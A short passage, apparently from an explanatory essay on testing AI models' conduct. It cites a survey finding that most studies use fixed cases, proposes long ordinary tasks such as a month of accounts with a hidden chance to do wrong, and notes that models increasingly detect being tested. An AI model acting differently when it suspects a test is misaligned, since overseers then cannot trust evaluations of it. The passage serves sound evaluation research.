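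Few tests would catch this. Of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey, 66 used fixed cases, and only two put models in situations that changed in response to the models' actions. To find out how a model behaves, a tester has to give it a long piece of ordinary work, such as a month of a company's accounts, with a chance to do wrong somewhere in the middle that nothing marks as a moral question. The model must also not detect that it is being tested, which is becoming difficult to arrange.
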